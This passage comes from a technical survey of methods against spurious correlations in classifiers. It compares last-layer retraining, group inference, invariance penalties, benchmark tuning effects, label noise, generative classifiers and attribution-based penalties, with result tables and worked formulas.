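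Creager and colleagues saw EIIL fail in this way on coloured digits. When more than 20% of labels were wrong, EIIL generalised better than IRM did with the original environments. But when fewer than 10% were wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour in training, so ERM did well and EIIL failed. Their Waterbirds results show that EIIL can succeed even when ERM does not fail completely, but how to choose a suitable reference model remained an open question.

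Lin and colleagues proved that outside information is necessary, and these methods supply it through an assumption about what a network learns first. If that assumption is wrong, they can damage a model that already used the intended feature.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that gives the wrong answer for a cow on sand may still contain the information needed to recognise the cow. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this possibility in a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

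1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze all the layers except the last, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common.

Suppose the original last layer computes a score of 3b + 2s, where b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, s is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and a positive score means "cow". A cow on sand gets −1, so the network calls it a camel. A new last layer that computes 0.2b + 3s from the same features gives it 2.8, so the network calls it a cow.

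Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks trained with ERM had learned to recognise the birds in Waterbirds. They trained networks on different versions of the data and also tested them on birds against plain grey backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
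| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Removing the background brought all the networks to about 94% or above, even the one that had never seen a waterbird on land. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it couldn't have learned the background shortcut from its training pictures. Yet it did about as badly on ordinary pictures as the one trained with the usual correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower worst-group accuracy too, so a low score doesn't prove that a network uses the shortcut.

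These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have been able to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the easy digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training examples, a new linear layer recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the harder images were clothing or other digits, recovery worked well even at 100% agreement, although the original network's worst-group accuracy was zero. These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who measured which feature determined the network's answer, not what its internal layers contained.

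Recovery was poor only when the digit always matched the label and the harder images were cars and trucks. DFR can't restore a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite Hermann and Lampinen, who found that networks suppress predictive features on some synthetic data sets.

Park and colleagues list worst-group accuracies that allow a comparison with group DRO. The figures come from a 2023 benchmark, except those for the coloured digits.

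| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 91.0% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 69.6% | 70.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 68.5% | 76.0% |
| Coloured digits, 80% correlation | 30.9% | 67.3% | 73.1% |

DFR's large lead on Waterbirds probably reflects a poor group DRO run, since Park and colleagues also quote 90.7% for group DRO with early stopping. On MultiNLI, DFR gains less than 2 points over ERM, perhaps because the features needed for the rare group are missing or because a linear layer can't use them.

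The two methods also learn from different data. DFR takes its balanced examples from the Waterbirds validation set, which contains 133 waterbirds on land, while group DRO uses the training set, which contains only 56. DFR needs far fewer group labels in total, but they must include examples of the rare groups. It also takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to reduce large ImageNet models' reliance on background and texture within minutes on one graphics processor.

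### Group and class balancing

Balancing the groups during ERM, as in the previous section, is simpler still. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Idrissi and colleagues showed in 2021 that subsampling and reweighting can compete with specialised methods if carefully tuned. Subsampling would leave only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures, 56 from each group.

*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes versions of balancing that need class labels but no group labels. These either discard examples from the larger classes or sample every class equally often.

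Class balancing doesn't remove the spurious correlation. On CelebA, it multiplies the odds of blond hair by 5.7 for both men and women, so the association between hair colour and gender stays the same. It can still improve accuracy on blond men, because the model becomes more likely to predict "blond".

Park and colleagues report that reweighting achieved worst-group accuracies of 86.9% on Waterbirds and 89.7% on CelebA. They describe the weights as based on class frequency but also say that group labels were available in training, so it isn't clear whether these figures come from balancing classes or groups.

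### Evidential alignment

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, retrain the last layer without reading any group labels. They first train it to output an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of the K classes, and define the model's uncertainty about an input as

$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_k(e_k+1)}.$$

With two classes, u is 1 if there is no evidence and 0.1 if the evidence totals 18. They then retrain the layer on half of the validation set, sampling the classes equally. Correctly classified examples get weight 1 and misclassified ones get weight u. A further penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

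Ye and colleagues describe this as upweighting misclassified examples, but u can't exceed 1, so the formula as printed gives them no more weight than correctly classified examples, and less when the first model was confident.

A simpler explanation for the gain on Waterbirds is the choice of data. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. This makes the procedure similar to DFR. Worst-group accuracy was 92.2%, against 92.9% for DFR, but only 83.0% with a tenth of the validation set instead of half.

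On CelebA, where the validation set keeps the natural imbalance, the method scored 84.4% and DFR scored 88.3%. The balance of the data can't explain all the differences between the two, since the method also did better than DFR on MultiNLI, 74.5% to 70.8%. On a chest X-ray collection with groups based on race and gender, the method scored 73.6%, DFR 72.7% and ERM 22.0%.

### Embedding regularisation

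Park and colleagues use group labels in their main experiments, but they also tested their method, SCER, with inferred environments. SCER averages the network's internal features over each group. Differences between backgrounds within a class give a spurious direction, Δ_spur, and differences between classes on the same background give a core direction, Δ_core. If β stands for the last layer's weights, SCER adds to the worst-group loss the term

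$$\lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{spur}})\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\|-\lambda_{\text{core}}\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{core}})\|\Delta_{\text{core}}\|.$$

S and C denote the two products without the λ factors. If the features are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and the spurious correlation is perfect in training, the worst-group error is usually Φ((S − C)/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With S = 2 and C = 1, the error is 69%, and reducing S to 0.5 lowers it to 40%.

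With group labels, SCER's worst-group accuracy was 91.7% on Waterbirds, 91.9% on CelebA and 77.9% on MultiNLI. Group DRO with early stopping scored 90.7%, 90.6% and 73.5%. The gap was larger on coloured digits when training omitted one of the four groups, with SCER scoring 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%.

In the test without labels, Park and colleagues used EIIL to infer the environments and then compared three objectives for the second stage. The table gives average test accuracy on coloured digits.

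| Second stage | Over 95% of examples assigned correctly | About 70% assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 58.5% | 53.7% |
| Group DRO | 68.2% | 54.6% |
| SCER | 72.6% | 65.1% |

IRM with the original environments scored 54.8%. Accurately inferred groups can therefore be more useful than recorded environments, probably because they separate the examples where colour is misleading. Group DRO lost most of its advantage when the group assignments were less accurate. Standard deviations across runs were as high as 8 points.

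### Latent group discovery

Garg and colleagues build the inferred groups into the classifier, which they call a neural classification tree:

1. Train the network for one to three passes through the data.
2. Split each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified examples and a "hard" branch of errors.
3. Train a separate output for each branch, first alone and then together with the whole network.
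4. Split again if accuracy on the inferred groups stays close to its best value so far.

The highest-scoring output determines the class and indicates whether the input resembles the easy or the hard examples of that class. After one split, the hard branches received 82.2% of landbirds on water, 74.4% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of blond men.

The method's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. On a five-class version of coloured digits with a 99.5% correlation, it was 72.9%, compared with 0.0% for ERM and 78.5% for group DRO with true group labels. The method did not improve on ERM in a digit task where the only difficulty was a shortage of eights, because the first model already recognised many of them. The tree scored 93.7% and ERM 93.9%.

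### Group labels in model selection

A method that trains without group labels still needs them if the developer uses them to choose the stopping point or other settings. JTT is openly tuned this way, and Liu and colleagues found validation group labels essential for tuning it and related methods. Park and colleagues selected every method in their comparison by worst-group accuracy, including those that ignore groups during training. Ye and colleagues list Learning from Failure as using no group labels, while Park and colleagues list it as needing them for validation.

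Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute because using it to choose a model would lead to the background rule on validation data like the 1,000 animal pictures. Using worst-class accuracy would lead to the same choice, since that rule is right for 95% of cows and 95% of camels. On CelebA's validation set, a model that recognised every blond woman and no blond man would still be right for 94% of blond people.

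However, the measured loss was small in one direct comparison. Ye and colleagues report results for BAM, a 2024 method that upweights the errors of a deliberately biased model. Its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 71.2% when group labels were used for selection and 70.8% when they were not. On CivilComments, it was 79.3% in both cases.

The next table compares worst-group accuracy across methods. The figures for evidential alignment come from Ye and colleagues, and the rest come from Garg and colleagues. GEORGE infers groups by clustering a network's internal features. ExMap instead clusters attribution maps, which score how much each part of an image affected the output.

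| Method | Group labels after ERM training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| JTT | For selection | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | For selection | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| DFR | For retraining and selection | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Evidential alignment | None | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |

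The more recent methods without group labels come close to DFR, but Waterbirds makes them look better than they are. Its validation set is balanced, so a model that relies on the background does badly even on average, and building such a set requires knowing the groups. The CelebA figures are better evidence because they come from an unbalanced validation set.

Garg and colleagues also tested their selection score, which is the lowest validation accuracy among the inferred groups. They compared how the score and true worst-group accuracy ranked successive versions of a model. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.43 on the task with few eights. The score was least reliable on this last task, where the first model had not relied strongly on a shortcut.

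Differences in tuning can matter more than the choice of method. For JTT, Park and colleagues list 72.0% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA. These figures are 14.7 and 11.1 points lower than those in the table, even though both sets of results used group labels for selection.

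## How the methods compare with well-tuned ordinary training

A reported gain over ERM can come from the new objective or from a poorly tuned baseline. To separate the two, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite in which every method gets the same networks, data and tuning budget.

### Equal tuning in DomainBed

The first version of DomainBed had nine training methods and seven image datasets, each split into environments. In PACS, for instance, the environments are styles of picture, including photographs and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random choices of *hyperparameters* for each method, which are settings such as λ that training doesn't adjust. They ran the whole study three times, training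 45,900 networks in total.

The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments under three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The middle rule holds out each training environment in turn and favours settings that do well on it.

| Method | Chosen on training environments | Chosen by leaving one training environment out | Chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
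| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Best of the other six | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. Group DRO used whole environments as its groups here, so its row does not test the version that corrects shortcuts on Waterbirds.

ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They point out that competing methods might gain from the same changes. *ERM++* (2023) later tuned ordinary training further and reported that it outscored all recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

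An equal search budget doesn't guarantee that every method is equally well tuned. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 84.9% for group DRO on Waterbirds using DomainBed's search, compared with the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Qiao and Low conclude that the range of settings searched may be far from complete. DomainBed's results are therefore stronger evidence that the gains are hard to obtain than that they don't exist.

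### What model selection does on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset in which a known cue reverses its correlation with the label. DomainBed tests on each of the dataset's three environments in turn, training on the other two, whereas the original experiment always tested on the one where colour is misleading. The next table shows the three cases separately.

| How often colour disagrees with the label in the hidden environment | ERM, chosen on training environments | IRM, chosen on training environments | ERM, chosen on the test environment | IRM, chosen on the test environment |
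|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 20% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Average | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

In the 90% row, both IRM columns come from the same trained networks. Some networks from the search scored about 65%, close to the original result, but selection on the training environments yielded networks that scored 10%.

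On validation data from the training environments, a network that relies on colour scores about 85%, while one that uses only the digit's shape can't exceed 75%. Choosing the penalty weight λ by the highest validation score therefore rules out any value large enough to stop the network from relying on colour.

Leaving out one training environment at a time doesn't solve this, because colour is still a good guide in the one left out. Both methods again scored 10.0% in the reversed environment. The rule also lowered ERM's score from 72.7% to 46.0% when the 10% environment was hidden. This is probably because one of the two remaining environments has reversed colours, so a network trained on either one does very badly on the other, and settings that make the network merely guess look best.

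Changing the selection rule raised IRM's accuracy in the reversed environment by 55 points and ERM's by 20. A paper that compared IRM tuned on the test environment with ERM tuned on the training environments would therefore report a gain of 55 points, although ERM could have gained 20 of them from the same information. The remaining 35 points are a real advantage of IRM, but only for a developer who has labelled data from the shifted environment and could also train on them. The same caution applies to the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, who chose λ with the cue reversed, and to methods that use group labels to choose a checkpoint.

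Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method come with its own selection rule, and that researchers clearly mark any results selected using the test environment. They limited such selection to 20 queries per method and didn't allow early stopping on the test data.

IRM's small lead in the last column of the first table also depends on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM trailed ERM by an average of 1.8 points.

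Adding one more environment can also change the result. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes two such additions. Accuracy in the reversed environment stayed far below the typical level when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the extra environment, but most of that gap closed when colour agreed only 20% of the time. The averages over the three training environments explain the difference. Colour is right 80% of the time in the first case and 63% in the second, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. In the second case, relying on shape therefore gives a lower average error than relying on colour, even in ordinary training.

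### Natural shifts and different kinds of imbalance

Researchers build most shortcut datasets by altering or resampling images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. One has 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 camera locations, and the test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training data. Another has 455,954 tissue images from five hospitals. A third has satellite images, with the test images taken later than the training images, and models are also evaluated on their accuracy in the worst region.

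Koh and colleagues found that models trained in the standard way performed substantially worse after the distribution shift on all ten datasets. The gap remained with existing methods designed for such shifts. The researchers also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

As on Waterbirds, such a drop may come from harder or unfamiliar images rather than a shortcut. Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop. They list several natural shifts, such as restaurant and business reviews by new users, that they left out because accuracy barely changed. So we can't learn from WILDS how often natural shifts cause failures.

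Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separated the causes more carefully. They compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained over 10,000 models. Each method got 16 random hyperparameter settings, and they ran the best one three times. They distinguish four problems, which we can illustrate with the animal pictures:

- *Spurious correlation*: most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.
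- *Attribute imbalance*: pictures on sand are rare for both animals.
- *Class imbalance*: there are far fewer camels than cows.
- *Attribute generalisation*: the test pictures include snow, which never appeared in training.

Their main comparison assumes that nobody has recorded the spurious feature, even for validation, so methods that need groups use the classes instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of the datasets and the average over all 12. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, and Living17 tests recognition of unfamiliar subtypes of animal.

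| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert | Living17 | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 41.7% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| Balanced sampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 66.8% | 74.3% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 74.7% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 60.4% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 13.7% | 26.4% | 52.9% |
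| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

DFR's average is 6.3 points above ERM's, which looks like a clearer success than anything in DomainBed, although CheXpert alone accounts for 45% of DFR's total gain and 60% of group DRO's. Simple balanced sampling does nearly as well on CheXpert, so the problem there was mainly that one class had too few examples. JTT did worse than ERM on CelebA, although it had reached 81.1% in a comparison that used group labels for selection.

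Yang and colleagues found that the methods consistently improved on ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, improved on it little under attribute imbalance, and did slightly worse under attribute generalisation. Balancing the data only for the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but not at all under attribute imbalance. Balancing the data used to train the internal features raised it by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance. Features learned by ERM therefore seem adequate for some shifts but not for others.

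These results probably understate how well group DRO works with proper group labels, since Yang and colleagues found that such labels greatly improved it. The table omits IRM, so it doesn't show whether invariance penalties help with these shifts.

Model selection again made a large difference. On six datasets, stopping training at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below what the best possible stopping point would have given. Stopping at the highest *worst-class* accuracy reduced that gap to 1.8 points. This rule is useful when the neglected group belongs to a rare class, although the gap was still 5.0 points on CelebA.

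Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision measures how often a predicted label is correct. If a model labels more X-rays as diseased, for example, it will miss fewer sick patients but raise more false alarms.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the term "distribution shift" covers two different problems. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes how an earlier benchmark, OoDBench+, distinguishes them. In a *diversity shift*, the new inputs are of a kind that training didn't cover, such as cartoons when the model was trained on photographs. In a *correlation shift*, a cue's link to the label weakens or reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, the environments in DomainBed change how the images look but probably carry no information about how images relate to labels. Six of the seven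 datasets therefore mostly test diversity shift, and there is no particular reason to expect a penalty on a shortcut to help with that.

A benchmark may even favour the shortcut. Suppose the test pictures of cows and camels come from another country, where the background matches the animal 92% of the time. The background rule is still more accurate than the shape rule, by 92% to 90%, so a method that removed the background rule would look worse than ERM. The ranking changes only when the match falls below 90%. Such a benchmark is misspecified as a test of shortcut removal, though it may be a fair test of how well a classifier would do in that country.

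If no cue reverses, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on new data, so a generally stronger classifier can be mistaken for one that relies less on shortcuts. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes this tendency in language models and proposes a correction, which is to predict each model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data and analyse only the difference between actual and predicted accuracy. If models that score 80% on familiar data usually score 70% on new data, then for a model that scores 80% and 73%, only the extra 3 points count.

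The ranking of methods can also change with the strength of the shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) trained ERM and more than 20 specialised methods on clean or slightly noisy digits, then tested them at ten levels of noise. Some methods were much better than ERM under heavy noise but much worse under light noise. The models that did best at one level could lose more than 10% at the next. ERM and the method that was best at the heaviest noise were both highly accurate on clean digits, but plots of which pixels mattered suggested that they used different patterns. ERM seemed to rely on small local details, which noise destroys. A benchmark with one fixed test set would measure each method at only one level of noise.

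Invariance penalties also need differences between environments that natural data may not provide. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if the training risks sum to at most δ, the squared gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is at most 2Lδ in every environment, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. This is because a smooth, non-negative loss can't be steep where its value is near zero. So a network that uses a shortcut to get a low loss in every training environment also gets a low penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis report that their extrapolated penalties did better than existing IRM variants on four image datasets.

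*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly argues that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds favour methods that use group information, because these datasets have simple cues whose strength changes a great deal. The changes in DomainBed's other datasets are subtler and involve many features at once. Even with a simple cue, the advantage may be small. In the paper's own version of Colored MNIST, IRM scored 72.0% to ERM's 69.0% with 500 training examples, and 91.0% to 90.0% with 2,000.

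### Label noise

The greyscale model in that last experiment reached 93.0% with 2,000 examples, well above the 75% ceiling that label noise imposes on the original Colored MNIST. Qiao and Low suggest why this matters by analysing a linear model with enough irrelevant input features to memorise every training example. The model can fit the data perfectly by using either the intended feature or the shortcut, and memorising the exceptions. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smaller weights.

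Let γ be the share of examples where the shortcut agrees with the true label, and η the share of labels that someone then flips at random. With n examples, the shortcut solution has to memorise

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

more examples than the intended one. For 1,000 animal pictures with γ = 0.95, and assuming that shape identifies every animal, this is 50 pictures if all the labels are right. If a quarter are wrong, the shape solution must memorise 250 pictures and the background solution 275, so the difference falls to 25. Qiao and Low prove that the shortcut solution has the smaller weights, with high probability, if its saving from using a simpler feature exceeds this number times the average cost of memorising an example. A stronger correlation and more label noise both make that easier to satisfy, and more data makes it harder.

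IRMv1 can interfere with the memorising. For a single example with label 1 and model output φ, its gradient is the ERM gradient multiplied by

$$1+2\lambda\varphi\big[\sigma(\varphi)+\varphi\,\sigma(\varphi)(1-\sigma(\varphi))-1\big].$$

With λ = 100, this factor is negative when the model gives the recorded label a probability between about 50% and 78%. In that range, training pushes the probability back towards 50%, so a wrong label is hard to memorise. V-REx has a similar effect. Group DRO only slows memorisation, which is consistent with its need for early stopping.

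On Colored MNIST, Qiao and Low found that ERM was competitive without label noise. As noise increased, IRM and V-REx clearly outperformed ERM, and group DRO came slightly behind them. When training ran four times as long with 25% noise, group DRO and ERM both memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx largely did not.

The advantage didn't carry over to photographs. Qiao and Low divided Waterbirds and CelebA into two environments each, one with twice as many minority examples as the other, and used pretrained networks. The next table shows worst-group accuracy.

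| Method | Waterbirds, clean labels | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, clean labels | CelebA, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.4% |
| V-REx | 78.3% | 66.6% | 73.9% | 69.9% |

V-REx did best in both noisy columns, but IRM did worse than ERM in both. On four DomainBed datasets with 25% noise, IRM averaged 59.9% and ERM 62.5%. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, averaged 64.0%.

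Qiao and Low offer several reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise. The correlation differed by less than two points between the two environments they made, compared with ten on Colored MNIST. A digit's colour is also plainly easier for a network to learn than its shape, but it's unclear whether a person's gender is easier to learn than their hair colour. So the penalties appear most useful when label noise, a strong and easy shortcut, and clearly different environments occur together. The text experiments with flipped labels fit this pattern.

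### Pretraining and larger models

Pretraining on more data is a simple alternative to these penalties. Yang and colleagues compared image networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the larger ImageNet-21K and the even larger SWAG collection. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly at each step. Changing the network's design had less predictable effects. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were sometimes better than convolutional networks and sometimes worse. The original BERT was competitive with other language models of its kind. *ERM++* reported a 15% improvement over plain ERM on a vision transformer, matching methods that also use large text encoders.

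Pretraining gives little protection against shifts that are rare in the pretraining data. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* tested CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of captioned images. CLIP learned many new tasks almost perfectly, but even a mild shift of an unfamiliar kind then reduced its accuracy disproportionately compared with networks trained from scratch. Further training on examples of that shift considerably improved its general robustness.

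*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a vision-language model to resist shortcuts it hasn't seen. The researchers fine-tuned two such models, with 11 and 7 billion parameters, on questions where a spurious cue is misleading, then tested them on other kinds of cue. Both models became more accurate on the new kinds as the number of kinds in the training set increased, but less accurate on questions without misleading cues. The researchers suspect that the models had partly learned another shortcut, which would be a problem for any training set made up mostly of questions with misleading cues.

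### Generative classifiers

In December 2025, Li and colleagues reported results for a method that changes the objective without naming any cue. An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. A *generative classifier* learns p(x|y), how likely the input is given each label, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

The image classifier uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. It adds noise to a picture, predicts that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. The text classifier uses a language model to calculate how probable the passage is after a marker for each label, and chooses the label that makes the passage most probable. Because the model has to account for the whole input, training still pushes it to learn features such as an animal's shape, even when another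 cue predicts the label.

Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and selected models by class-balanced accuracy on familiar data, without group labels. Each cell gives accuracy on familiar data, then accuracy after the shift or on the worst group. Camelyon17 and FMoW are the tissue and satellite datasets from WILDS.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR with class balancing | Generative classifier |
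|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 90.8% / 31.6% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 94.1% / 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 39.3% / 26.1% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 90.1% / 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier was the most accurate after the shift on all five datasets, and it also beat JTT and Learning from Failure. On CelebA it led DFR by only half a point, and on CivilComments it lost more than ten points of ordinary accuracy. Its largest gain was on Waterbirds, but it may not have relied less on the background. Li and colleagues found that its scores on Waterbirds and FMoW lay on the same trend line as those of ordinary classifiers, so its worst-group accuracy was about what would be expected from its higher accuracy on familiar data. The results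 on CelebA and CivilComments are better evidence of a real difference.

A control experiment on CivilComments used the same network and varied only the training objective. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the network learned p(y|x), 35.4% when it also learned to predict the text, and 61.4% when it learned p(x|y). On Waterbirds, larger image classifiers didn't close the gap with the diffusion model, so the diffusion model's size probably doesn't explain its advantage.

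The method depends on the intended feature being consistent. In a simplified problem with normally distributed features, a linear generative classifier largely ignored the shortcut after only 16 examples when the intended feature had a standard deviation of 0.15. When the standard deviation was 0.6, it did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. The method might therefore fail on Colored MNIST, where shape predicts the label less reliably than colour does in the training data.

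Pretraining also complicates the comparison. The generative classifier scored 79.4% on Waterbirds, far above the 32.2% for ERM trained from scratch but below the 89.0% that Yang and colleagues obtained with DFR. Classifying one picture takes many passes through the diffusion model for every possible label, and Li and colleagues say this currently requires too much computation to be practical.

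## Penalising a model for using the wrong parts of the input

A generative classifier doesn't need anyone to name the cue, but in many images a person can point to it, such as the grass under a cow or the metal token on an X-ray. The rationale then marks evidence the model should ignore. To train with it, we need to know how much the model relies on the marked region. An *attribution map* estimates this by scoring each input feature.

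### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest attribution map is the *input gradient*, the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. A pixel gets a large score if slightly changing its brightness would noticeably change the probability of "cow". But the gradient describes only the effect of slight changes. When a model gives "cow" a probability of 99.9%, such changes may barely affect the output, even if replacing the whole background would change the model's answer.

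Pixel gradients also distinguish poorly between classes. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two animals can look almost the same, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, point out. Their method uses the last convolutional layer of the network instead of the pixels. This layer produces a set of coarse grids A^k, each of which records where the network has detected some pattern. If y^c is the score for class c and Z the number of cells in a grid, the map is

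$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a grid that responds to grass has the value 3 in one cell and a weight α of 0.5, and a grid that responds to legs has the value 1 there and a weight of 0.4. The cell's score for "cow" is then 1.9. The map shows which regions support a class, but only roughly. In VGG, an older image network, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide.

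### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the input gradient into a penalty. A person supplies a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. With ŷ_nk for the predicted probability of class k, the loss is

$$-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

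The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which rewards right answers. The second penalises sensitivity to the marked features, and the third keeps the weights small. An example without a mask adds nothing to the second term.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features because nobody knows how large the gradients of relevant ones should be. They also chose to use a penalty rather than delete the marked pixels, because human masks can be imprecise.

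A logistic model shows how a mask changes the weights. Let x be 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let s be 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's. The model gives "cow" the probability p = σ(wx + vs), and an annotator's mask marks x as irrelevant. The derivative of log p with respect to x is w(1 − p), and that of log(1 − p) is −wp. Their sum is w(1 − 2p), and the penalty is the square of that sum, (w(1 − 2p))². The next table gives this penalty for w = 2, along with the version that uses only the predicted class.

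| Probability of "cow" | Change in p per unit of x | Penalty as written | Penalty, predicted class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.98 | 0.00 |

The logarithms keep the penalty large when the model is confident, where the gradient of p itself almost vanishes. But the penalty is zero when the model is undecided between the two classes, which is where the background has the most influence on p. With more than two classes, it is also zero if the model gives them all equal probability. This matters little in a logistic model, because every example shares the weight w and the penalty on confident examples will shrink it. A deep network could in principle stay sensitive to the background only on undecided inputs. The predicted-class version of the penalty instead almost vanishes when the model is confident.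 Ross and colleagues found the two versions comparable in practice, with the summed version slightly more stable.

To update w, training differentiates the penalty again, this time with respect to the weight:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,w^2(1-2p)^2=2w(1-2p)^2-4w^2(1-2p)\,p(1-p)\,x.$$

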